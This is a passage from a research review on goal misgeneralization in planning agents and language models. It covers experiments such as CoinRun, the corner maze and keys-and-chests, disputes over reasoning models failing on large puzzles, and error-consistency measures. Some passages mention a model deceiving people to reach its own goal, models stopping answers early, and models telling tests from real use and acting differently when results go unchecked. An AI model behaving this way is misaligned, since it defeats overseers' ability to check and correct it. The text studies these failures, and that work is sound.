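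Langosco and colleagues tested whether their definition, which compares an "agent" explanation of a run with a "device" explanation, can distinguish pursuing a different goal from simply failing. They generated runs on a 20×20 grid that imitated different policies. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when the runs always headed for the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when they moved at random unless they happened to meet a memorized route. The definition therefore works on clear cases that the researchers constructed themselves, but they note that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

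### Coins, corners and keys

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

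Varying the level layouts did not prevent this, because the coin's position stayed the same. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere in it. The agent trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have collected coins only by running into them.

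"Reach the coin", "reach the end wall" and "move right" all fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested the last two goals against each other by letting the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the estimates from the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. The critic's estimates therefore fit "reach the end wall", even though the agent's actions fit "move right".

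In their maze experiment, the researchers trained an agent, a mouse, to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in that corner, and widened the region in steps from one square to 16 squares across. The wider the region, the better the agents were at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they continued to favour the corner until the region was quite large, whereas a little variety had been enough in CoinRun.

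In "keys and chests", the agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. Even so, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

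This case is less clear-cut than the corner maze. An agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would have earned nothing in training, so the two goals were not ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense. The learned goal must be closer to "collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests", as Langosco and colleagues describe it. They do not report how often the agent collected unnecessary keys. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it succeeded at collecting keys more often than at opening chests.

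### Fewer unknowns, fewer trees and longer runs

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model, without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues about sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each example, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. They then tested it on sums with none, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

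With one or three unknowns, the model asked the right number of questions, so it had not learned to ask exactly two. With no unknowns, it asked a needless question, even though the prompt said to answer once all the values were known. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, and after the user replied "6" it gave the right answer. Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The model did well when the number of unknowns rose from two to three and failed only when it fell to zero, so the experiment is evidence about changing the number of unknowns but not about larger problems. "Start with a question" is also a rule, and the experiment does not show that the model would pursue a question by other means.

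In another of their experiments, the agent's own actions reduced the number of objects. The agent was rewarded for chopping down trees on a 10×10 grid and learned continuously, without restarting. New trees appeared more slowly when fewer were left. Under the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree was about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, there were usually about ten trees, so learning to chop better served both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment. It later learned to chop sustainably, but only after a long period with almost no reward.

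The experiment closest to a pure size shift changed only the length of the run. On a 14×14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters, the agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples after that. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step runs, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step runs.

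After the early part of a long run, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. Agents trained on short runs still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps, while agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The agents trained on short runs pursued the wrong goal only partly, since they did shift somewhat towards apples. Their failure also depended on the monsters being gone, because collecting shields for 200 steps would have been sensible if the monsters had survived.

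### Has anyone changed only the size?

The table shows what changed in each experiment.

| Experiment | Training | Test | What changed | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | Partner chooses correctly | Partner chooses wrongly | Partner's behaviour | Following the partner |
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Position | Moving right |
| Corner maze | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | Position | The corner |
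| Keys and chests | Two chests per key | Two keys per chest | Ratio | Keys, including useless ones |
| Sums | Two unknowns | None, one or three | Count | A needless question when there were none |
| Trees | Usually about ten trees | Few trees | Count, through the agent's own skill | Chopping fast |
| Monsters | 25 steps | 200 steps | Length of the run | Apples and too many shields |

No published experiment appears to have shown an agent competently pursuing a different goal when only the size of the map or the number of objects increased. The monster experiment comes closest, but it lengthened only the run and found a partly wrong goal. The lack of an example is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few researchers have looked for them. Studies of larger planning problems mostly report coverage, which cannot reveal a wrong goal. Studies of wrong goals mostly move objects or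 change their proportions. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these examples do not show how common it is.

Larger problems could expose a wrong goal if, for example, they change the ratio of keys to chests in the keys-and-chests environment. Suppose the training levels have three keys and six chests. A level with 30 keys and 60 chests is ten times larger, but every key is still useful, so an agent that values keys too highly still does well. A level with 30 keys and six chests is smaller than that, but it reveals the mistake because most of the keys are useless. The edge-counting networks had a similar weakness, because the wrong rules gave the right answer at every size as long as the ratio of edges to nodes stayed the same. A larger test that keeps all the proportions of the training instances can therefore miss a wrong goal.

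### Several goals in one network

The network's behaviour in the corner maze is more complicated than one goal replacing another. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with cheese in the 5×5 region at the top right. In the roughly 5,200 test mazes, the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

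The network's choices were partly predictable. A statistical model predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The model used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The network was less likely to go for the cheese when these three distances were greater. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, although only steps would matter to an agent planning the shortest route. These two distances are strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

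Mini and colleagues say that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which it pursues. A researcher who tested only mazes with cheese near the corner might therefore conclude that the network had learned the intended goal, while one who tested only distant cheese might conclude that it had not. Networks trained with cheese in a region only one or two squares wide never went for cheese outside the 5×5 corner.

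About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, with high values at the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze that had its cheese in a different place, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting a single value, out of 32,768, to a high number often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

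This control was incomplete, and it was weaker in larger mazes and for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing the 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. Still, the experiments show that the network had the information and skill to reach cheese in new places and often went to the corner anyway, so its failures are hard to explain by a lack of ability alone.

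### What predicts the goal an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues tested which goal an agent learns when several fit the training data, using a visual cue instead of a position. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. This counts as a wrong goal only if the designers wanted the agent to follow shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

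Brown and Young studied the question with many more agents, training 108 in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. The researchers then measured each agent's preferences between pairs of objects, using 100 runs for each pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

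Salience, or how readily the network learns to respond to a feature, and the order of training both helped predict the agents' preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem. The networks and images differed, so neither result gives a general rule. Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the agents learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

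Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of how training changes an agent's preferences. In a simplified version, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. An agent that reaches one of two objects chooses the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}}$$

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values of the objects. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase between its features in proportion to the square of their salience. In an invented example, the fixed level is 5, all values start at zero, and "cross" is twice as salient as any colour, so it gets four fifths of each increase.

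| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After further training on black crosses | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross already has a value of 4, so training adds only 1. Black gets 0.2 of this, compared with 1 if the agent had trained only on black crosses. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. A red cross now has a value of 5.8 and a black cross has a value of 5, so the agent would choose the red one about 69% of the time, even though it trained on black crosses most recently.

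The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. The researchers fitted it to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Estimating how salient each feature is also requires preference data from other trained agents, because the network's design alone is not enough.

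All the mazes were the same size, and all the agents used the same network design and training algorithm. But early goals could also persist in planners that train on small instances before larger ones, so later training might not fully remove a proxy goal learned on the small ones. No one seems to have tested this.

### Is a goal only a description?

One objection to these results is that "goal" may be only an observer's name for a rule. The CoinRun agent might have only a rule for moving right and jumping over obstacles. Shah and colleagues partly accept this. They base their definition on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which an observer treats a system as having goals when this describes its behaviour well.

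Both a goal and a rule can predict what an agent will do in new situations. The rule of dead-end filling predicted nearly all of DT-Net's outputs, so there was no need to attribute a goal to that network. A goal is more useful than a rule when an agent reaches the same result through different actions. In the corner maze example, the agent had to turn in different directions in each new maze, so its moves in one maze would not predict its moves in the next, but the goal "go to the corner" would.

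A target can take much less information to describe than a route. Choosing one target square on a 20×20 grid takes about 9 bits, since there are 400 possibilities. Listing a 20-step route, with four possible moves at each step, takes 40 bits, and another route needs another list. However, a short rule such as "move right whenever possible" can be shorter than either. This is why CoinRun, probably the best-known example of a wrong goal, is also one of the easiest to describe as a rule. The agent did not stop or turn back where the coin used to be.

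Langosco and colleagues' test does not settle this point. In their grid experiment, the devices received only the type of square directly ahead, while the agents received their coordinates. The set of devices therefore excluded simple coordinate-based rules, such as "go up and right", that could compete with the goal explanation. A fairer comparison would give the devices and agents the same information.

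The preferences that Brown and Young measured are better evidence for goals. Scores for the objects, fitted to some of an agent's choices, usually predicted the rest. The rule "approach the object with the higher score" would also describe this behaviour, and it differs little from a goal in the behavioural sense because it refers to the object the agent ends up reaching. Neither these preferences nor the channels that Mini and colleagues found establish a goal in the stricter sense of Ngo and colleagues, which requires the system to choose actions by predicting their outcomes. The channels record where the cheese is, but the experiments did not show that the network predicts where its actions will lead.

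The distinction between pursuing a wrong goal and lacking ability can also blur inside a planner. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a useful description of behaviour, but it studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. If an agent misjudges its abilities and takes an impossible target to be reachable, it pursues the wrong target. Better estimates would reduce both kinds of failure. On a larger map, such an agent could head competently towards a place it can never reach, and a researcher would have to examine its estimates to find out why.

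## Do current language models keep to the goal and the rules on larger tasks?

The planners described so far each trained on particular kinds of problem, and researchers knew the size of the training instances. A general-purpose language model reads a description of a domain and an instance and writes a plan, but outsiders don't know which planning problems were in its training data. A test on larger tasks can therefore show whether success falls with size, but not whether the model has gone beyond the sizes it trained on. The newest models tested below date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

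### Plans for hundreds of objects

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new instances for each of eight domains, using the size ranges of the 2023 planning competition. Blocksworld instances had 5 to 477 blocks, and Spanner instances had up to 474 spanners. Each model received the domain and the instance in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, with worked examples from two other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked its plan.

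The table gives coverage in percent. Scorpion Maidu won one track of the competition, and LAMA is the conventional planner from the graph-network comparisons. The last column repeats the results of Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner's greedy policies, which they tested on different instances from the same competition.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA | Greedy graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
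| Spanner | 100 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Childsnack | 98 | 84 | 51 | 40 | 41 |
| Miconic | 80 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 76 | 47 | 64 | 62 | 100 |
| Transport | 67 | 60 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Floortile | 56 | 22 | 47 | 22 | 20 |
| Rovers | 36 | 31 | 69 | 76 | 24 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 33 | 49 | 47 | 14 |
| All eight | 68 | 57 | 65 | 57 | 59 |

LAMA solved 57% of these instances and 56% of the earlier ones in the same domains, so the two sets seem about equally hard. The graph networks, which were trained separately for each domain, still did better than the language models in Blocksworld and Miconic. One likely reason is that a graph network receives the true state before every action, while a language model without tools has to keep track of the state for hundreds of steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often followed the general policy that starts by moving every block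 to the table, so some of its failures there may be mistakes in carrying out a correct rule. The published results record only whether a plan was valid, not whether a failed plan included an illegal action or stopped too soon.

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 instances, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, including one elevator problem with a plan of 1,729 steps.

A model might also have learned a rule that depends on familiar words such as "stack" instead of on the structure of the problem. To test this, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings. The number of instances solved fell only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1. In its reasoning, Gemini often recognized four of the domains despite the new names, but it never recognized the other four. In the four it never recognized, it lost only 7 of the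 141 instances it had solved before, so remembering a familiar domain can't explain most of its success.

High scores on other benchmarks are weaker evidence of how models perform on larger problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems in PlanBench, a common test set, without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but solved every problem in three of the four domains within a PDDL-based pipeline. However, Corrêa and colleagues note that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

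### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that language models fail beyond a certain size comes from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles:

- Towers of Hanoi, with a growing number of disks
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places
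- River Crossing, in which pairs of an actor and an agent share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present
- Blocksworld

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer.

Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for Towers of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no difference. Claude's mistakes were also irregular in Towers of Hanoi, where it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving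 abilities that generalize.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected to the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. They also asked for the shortest plan in Blocksworld, which is NP-hard to find, although they would have accepted any valid plan. In Towers of Hanoi, the answers may have exceeded the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take 40,950 tokens, but 13 take 81,910, which is over the limit.

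The length limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks, because eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though the trials were few.

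Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to test the objections about the Towers of Hanoi and River Crossing. For the Towers of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position already reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answers does not fully explain the failures.

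The objection about River Crossing held up much better. When the puzzle was solvable, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. A short rule is enough for this largest instance, because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of objects was a poor guide to difficulty.

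Newer models still lose accuracy sharply on larger problems. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size, which differed between puzzles. They argue that the accuracy of a model applying a real algorithm should decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests shallow pattern matching.

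That inference is weak for Towers of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, solves the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the 12-disk puzzle 1.7%. Utsho and colleagues give the formula behind these figures and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A planner with the right rule and a tiny error rate would therefore fail their test for a real algorithm.

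Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate does not fit real models well, and proposed a different formula. They assume that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long task and cause a wrong answer once they cross a threshold. The formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can occur. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

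$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

For example, a made-up noise rate of 0.0001 gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The full formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, but failed completely on one task. The formula could explain the collapse in accuracy without the model ever switching to a different rule. But it predicts only how often answers are wrong, so a good fit doesn't show that the mistakes are random.

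Stronger evidence comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which reports solving the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake in any of its 1,048,575 moves. The system asked language models for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Voting removes scattered errors but keeps any error that most of the answers share, so the models can't have been applying a consistently wrong rule to single moves. The result doesn't show what the models do when they have to write hundreds of moves in one answer.

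Some models also stay accurate on long tasks. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on working out which items are equivalent, which involves reasoning but no planning. GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had error rates of only about 1% at the largest size, 144.

### Illegal moves, early stops and full outputs

A failed plan can have several causes, and they bear differently on goals and rules.

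| What happens | Example | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| An action is illegal | Claude's first wrong move in Towers of Hanoi | A wrong rule, or a wrong idea of the current state |
| The answer stops early | The model that stopped "to avoid making this too long" | A different goal, or an inability to continue |
| The output limit cuts off the answer | 13 disks with a limit of 64,000 tokens | Nothing about the goal or the rule |
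| The actions are legal but never reach the goal | Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, discussing their next moves, went back and forth indefinitely | Most likely a capability failure |

A model that knows a large disk may not go on a smaller one can still make an illegal move if it loses track of where the disks are. *LEAD* (2026) separates errors in tracking the state from errors in choosing the action. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model has to write down both the move and the resulting state at every step. If the move is right for the state the model wrote down, but that state is wrong, the model failed to track the state. A move that contradicts the strategy when the recorded state is correct is an error in choosing the action.

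The early stops come closest to goal misgeneralization. With three disks, "list every move" and "give a reasonably short answer" lead to the same seven-move list. With 12 disks the two goals conflict, and a model that stops and says the pattern continues has chosen the shorter answer. The programs that models wrote in Lawsen's test suggest that they also knew the method, and Shah and colleagues' definition requires this kind of ability. However, writing a short program is easier than carrying out thousands of moves, so the programs don't prove that the models could have finished the list. The evidence for deliberate stopping is mostly anecdotal, and Gemini's failures on short requests must have another cause. A better test would be to vary the instruction about length and see whether the stopping point changes.

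### Are the errors consistent?

A model that pursues a wrong goal should make similar mistakes each time it attempts the same task, whereas a model that merely loses its way should fail differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They split a model's error over repeated attempts into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

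Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is 0 if every attempt fails in the same way and 1 if the answers scatter but are right on average.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were less consistent on questions that needed longer reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others but varied more. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, although that last trend was noisy. They concluded that advanced systems are likely to fail on complex tasks in ways that don't serve any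 stable goal.

None of these tasks was a planning problem of growing size. The closest was an artificial one, in which transformers learned to copy the steps of a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Their errors became less consistent as they took more steps on their own. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as the models learning the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But every training example came from a program with the right objective, and the transformers had no proxy goal to learn instead, so the experiment can't show how often a model would learn a proxy when the training data allow one.

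Critics also questioned the meaning of "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM pointed out that incoherence is measured as a share of a model's error, so a model that rarely fails can still score as highly incoherent. RobertM also argued that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that on some questions, long reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer choices. The link between reasoning length and inconsistency would then come from the questions rather than the models.

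In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the study's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the link to goals, arguing that an AI that deceives people to reach its own goal would consistently bring about an outcome they don't want, which the measurement would count as bias.

### What variance does not rule out

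In the Delivery example, the result depends heavily on what an evaluator measures. Suppose three policies each attempt the same ten-package instance many times and deliver an average of three packages per attempt. The evaluator can record whether each package arrived, much as Hägele and colleagues recorded which software tests a program passed, or just count the deliveries.

| Policy | Incoherence, each package recorded | Incoherence, deliveries counted |
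|---|---|---|
| Delivers the same three packages every time | 0% | 0% |
| Delivers a random three, then parks | 30% | 0% |
| Delivers each package with probability 0.3 | 30% | 4% |

The second policy has a fixed limit of three packages and the third has no limit, but recording each package gives them the same score. Counting the deliveries makes both look consistent, the third because its average of three is so far from ten that the scatter hardly matters. This supports RobertM's point that bias alone is not evidence of a wrong goal.

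If a model competently pursued a wrong goal in only a few runs, this would also appear as variance. Suppose a model does what people want in 99% of its runs and pursues the same harmful goal in the other 1%. If harm counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average error is 0.01, the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so the incoherence is 99%. High variance therefore makes it unlikely that a model pursues one wrong goal in every run of a task, but the model could still pursue that goal in some runs, or different wrong goals in different runs.

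Most small planning networks raise the opposite problem, because a greedy policy fails the same way every time on the same instance, even if its behaviour there is aimless. Its incoherence across repeated runs would be zero. To find a consistent rule in such a network, researchers have to compare its failures across instances, as Knutson and colleagues did when they matched DT-Net's mistakes with those of dead-end filling.

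### Losing the goal during a long run

On long runs, an agent may also gradually start working towards a different goal while its instructions stay the same, which is known as goal drift. In Shah and colleagues' monster experiment, by contrast, the agents kept the preferences they had learned and only their surroundings changed.

Inconsistent results over long runs are not enough to show that an agent's goal has drifted. In Hägele and colleagues' programming tasks, attempts with more actions than usual passed a less consistent set of tests, though their average scores were similar. These results show which parts of the software worked, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. An agent that can't correct an early mistake may end up far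 from its goal even if the goal stayed the same.

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by pausing a long run and giving a fresh copy of the agent the same state and the original instructions. If the fresh copy finishes the task and the original does not, the cause must lie in the history of the run. But a long history can also simply confuse an agent, so researchers would then have to check whether the original agents move towards the same alternative goal in repeated runs.

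### Writing a program instead of a plan

A language model can avoid long chains of steps by writing a program that produces the plan. The program is the same length for ten packages as for a thousand, and the computer that runs it keeps track of the state. Lawsen's 15-disk test was a simple example.

GenePlan is a more general method. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, had GPT-4o write Python planners for whole domains and improved them by a form of evolution. The method repeats the following steps:

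1. Run each planner on a set of training instances and check its plans. Its score is the average plan length, with a large penalty for every instance it fails to solve.
2. Choose some of the planners as parents, with a preference for low scores.
3. Show the parents to the language model, along with any error messages, and ask for a new planner.
4. After a number of new planners, discard the worst ones and begin the next generation.

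A planner with average score *f* is selected as a parent with probability proportional to *e*^(−*f*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls from 50 to 10 within each generation. At first, a planner scoring 30 is about 1.5 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 50. By the end, it is about 7.4 times as likely. The search therefore covers a wide range of ideas early and concentrates on the best ones later.

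Across eight domains, the evolved planners averaged 0.91 for plan quality, where 1 is best, and took about half a second per instance. The best conventional planners scored 0.93 with up to 30 minutes per instance, while an earlier way of prompting for programs or plans step by step scored 0.64. Producing an evolved planner cost $1.82 on average. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results depend more on the method than on the model's strength.

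If a model writes each plan directly, its mistakes may differ between attempts, and voting can remove some of them. Having the model write a program instead removes execution errors, but the program can still contain a wrong idea. If the program is fixed and makes no random choices, it repeats the resulting mistake whenever the same conditions arise, as the Driverlog policy did with its faulty distance feature.

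GenePlan's score does not fully protect against this, because it covers only the training instances. A planner that finds slightly shorter plans on those instances could replace one that works at more sizes. GenePlan's users can at least read the code, and the Lean proofs described earlier give stronger assurance because they cover infinitely many instances. Without a proof, the main check is testing on larger instances. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues designed such tests for instances of size 10 to 100 in *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*. They warn that a good average can hide failures on rare but important instances.

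### Supervising tasks that are too large to check

These questions matter beyond puzzles because people can reward good behaviour and correct bad behaviour in AI systems only where they can tell the two apart. A supervisor can easily check a delivery plan for three packages, but may not be able to judge a plan for a whole company's logistics. For tasks of that size, the supervisor has to hope that the system carries over the intended goal and rules from tasks that people could check. Researchers call this carry-over easy-to-hard generalization. The earlier sections showed that correct behaviour on small tasks does not by itself determine what a system will do on large ones.

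Classical planning is useful for studying this because a program can check even a thousand-step plan. Researchers can therefore train a system only on small instances, as if they could not check larger ones, and then grade it on the large ones. The graph-network experiments already do this, with mixed results. The Blocksworld policy that did best in validation solved every large instance, but some runs with other random seeds did worse. Tong and colleagues' transformers improved greatly on long paths when training included a few paths slightly longer than those, but shorter ones helped little. Supervisors who can't check the target tasks would lack these harder examples.

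Experiments on small planning networks support the general argument, but they don't show how often large language models fail. These networks learn each domain from scratch, whereas a language model can draw on algorithms from its training data, as Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently did in Blocksworld. Easy-to-hard generalization is therefore probably less difficult for a language model than the small-network results suggest.

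Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this could treat the size of a task as a clue to whether anyone will check the result, and so behave differently on large tasks. Nothing in the training of a small Blocksworld network would teach it to do this, so in this respect experiments on such networks may make the move to larger tasks look safer than it is for language models.

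People can also divide a large task into steps that are small enough to check, much as the million-step system divided the Towers of Hanoi. This works well for rules that apply to single actions, such as never placing a disk on a smaller one, but less well for goals. For example, every action of the parking policy is legal and each of its three deliveries is correct, so a supervisor has to know that seven packages remain to notice the failure. On a large enough task, it may be impossible for anyone to check what remains.

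## How can a wrong rule be found or prevented?

Running a policy on larger and larger instances shows the size at which it fails. Finding out which rule it follows takes more varied tests, and preventing a wrong rule usually requires changing how the policy learns.

### Measuring coverage at each size

Competition test sets skip many sizes and have few instances at the others, so a policy's coverage at any one size is usually 0% or 100%. Gros and colleagues instead generate new instances at every size. Many combinations of objects add up to the same size, so a program finds those that the domain's instance generator allows and picks among them at random.

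The policy attempts one instance after another until the estimate of its coverage is precise enough. Gros and colleagues required a margin of 5 percentage points either way at 90% confidence. They stopped increasing the size once coverage had fallen below 30% at two sizes in a row. If the true coverage is *p* and the margin is *ε*, the number of runs needed at one size is roughly

$$m\approx\frac{1.645^2\;p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

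| Margin | Runs at 50% coverage | Runs at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 68 | 24 |
| ±5 points | 271 | 97 |
| ±1 point | 6,765 | 2,435 |

The 90% confidence applies to each size separately, so in a test of 50 sizes, about five estimates may be off by more than the margin. Failures on rare kinds of instance can also go unnoticed. If a policy fails only on a kind that makes up 1% of the instances, its coverage falls by one percentage point, well within a margin of five points.

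A coverage curve also doesn't distinguish the parking policy from the wandering one. But Gros and colleagues note that their method can estimate any property of a run, which could include the number of packages delivered.

### Instances that the tests leave out

A coverage estimate applies only to the kinds of instance that the generator produces. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to test other kinds by having a language model write the generators. The user writes a program that checks whether an instance is legal and, optionally, a logical description of a narrower class. The model corrects its generator in response to error messages, and a final check rejects any instance that breaks the user's conditions. Producing 20 generators for ten domains cost about $4 in total.

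They used these generators to test several planners on 50 instances at each of ten sizes, from 10 to 100 objects. With 50 runs per size, the margin of error at 90% confidence is about plus or minus 12 percentage points when coverage is 50%, and 7 points when coverage is 90%.

One test used Satellite, a domain in which satellites switch on instruments, calibrate them and take images. A language model wrote the planner, a Python program, using the method from *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025). In this method, the model first describes a strategy in pseudocode and corrects it by trying it on a few example problems. It then turns the strategy into Python and debugs the program on example problems.

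The Satellite program solved 80% to 100% of the ordinary instances at every size up to 100, but its coverage dropped sharply when every satellite started with an instrument already switched on. The program had a bug that could make it fail in this situation, and no training instance had started this way. Larger instances would not have exposed the bug unless they also started with an instrument switched on.

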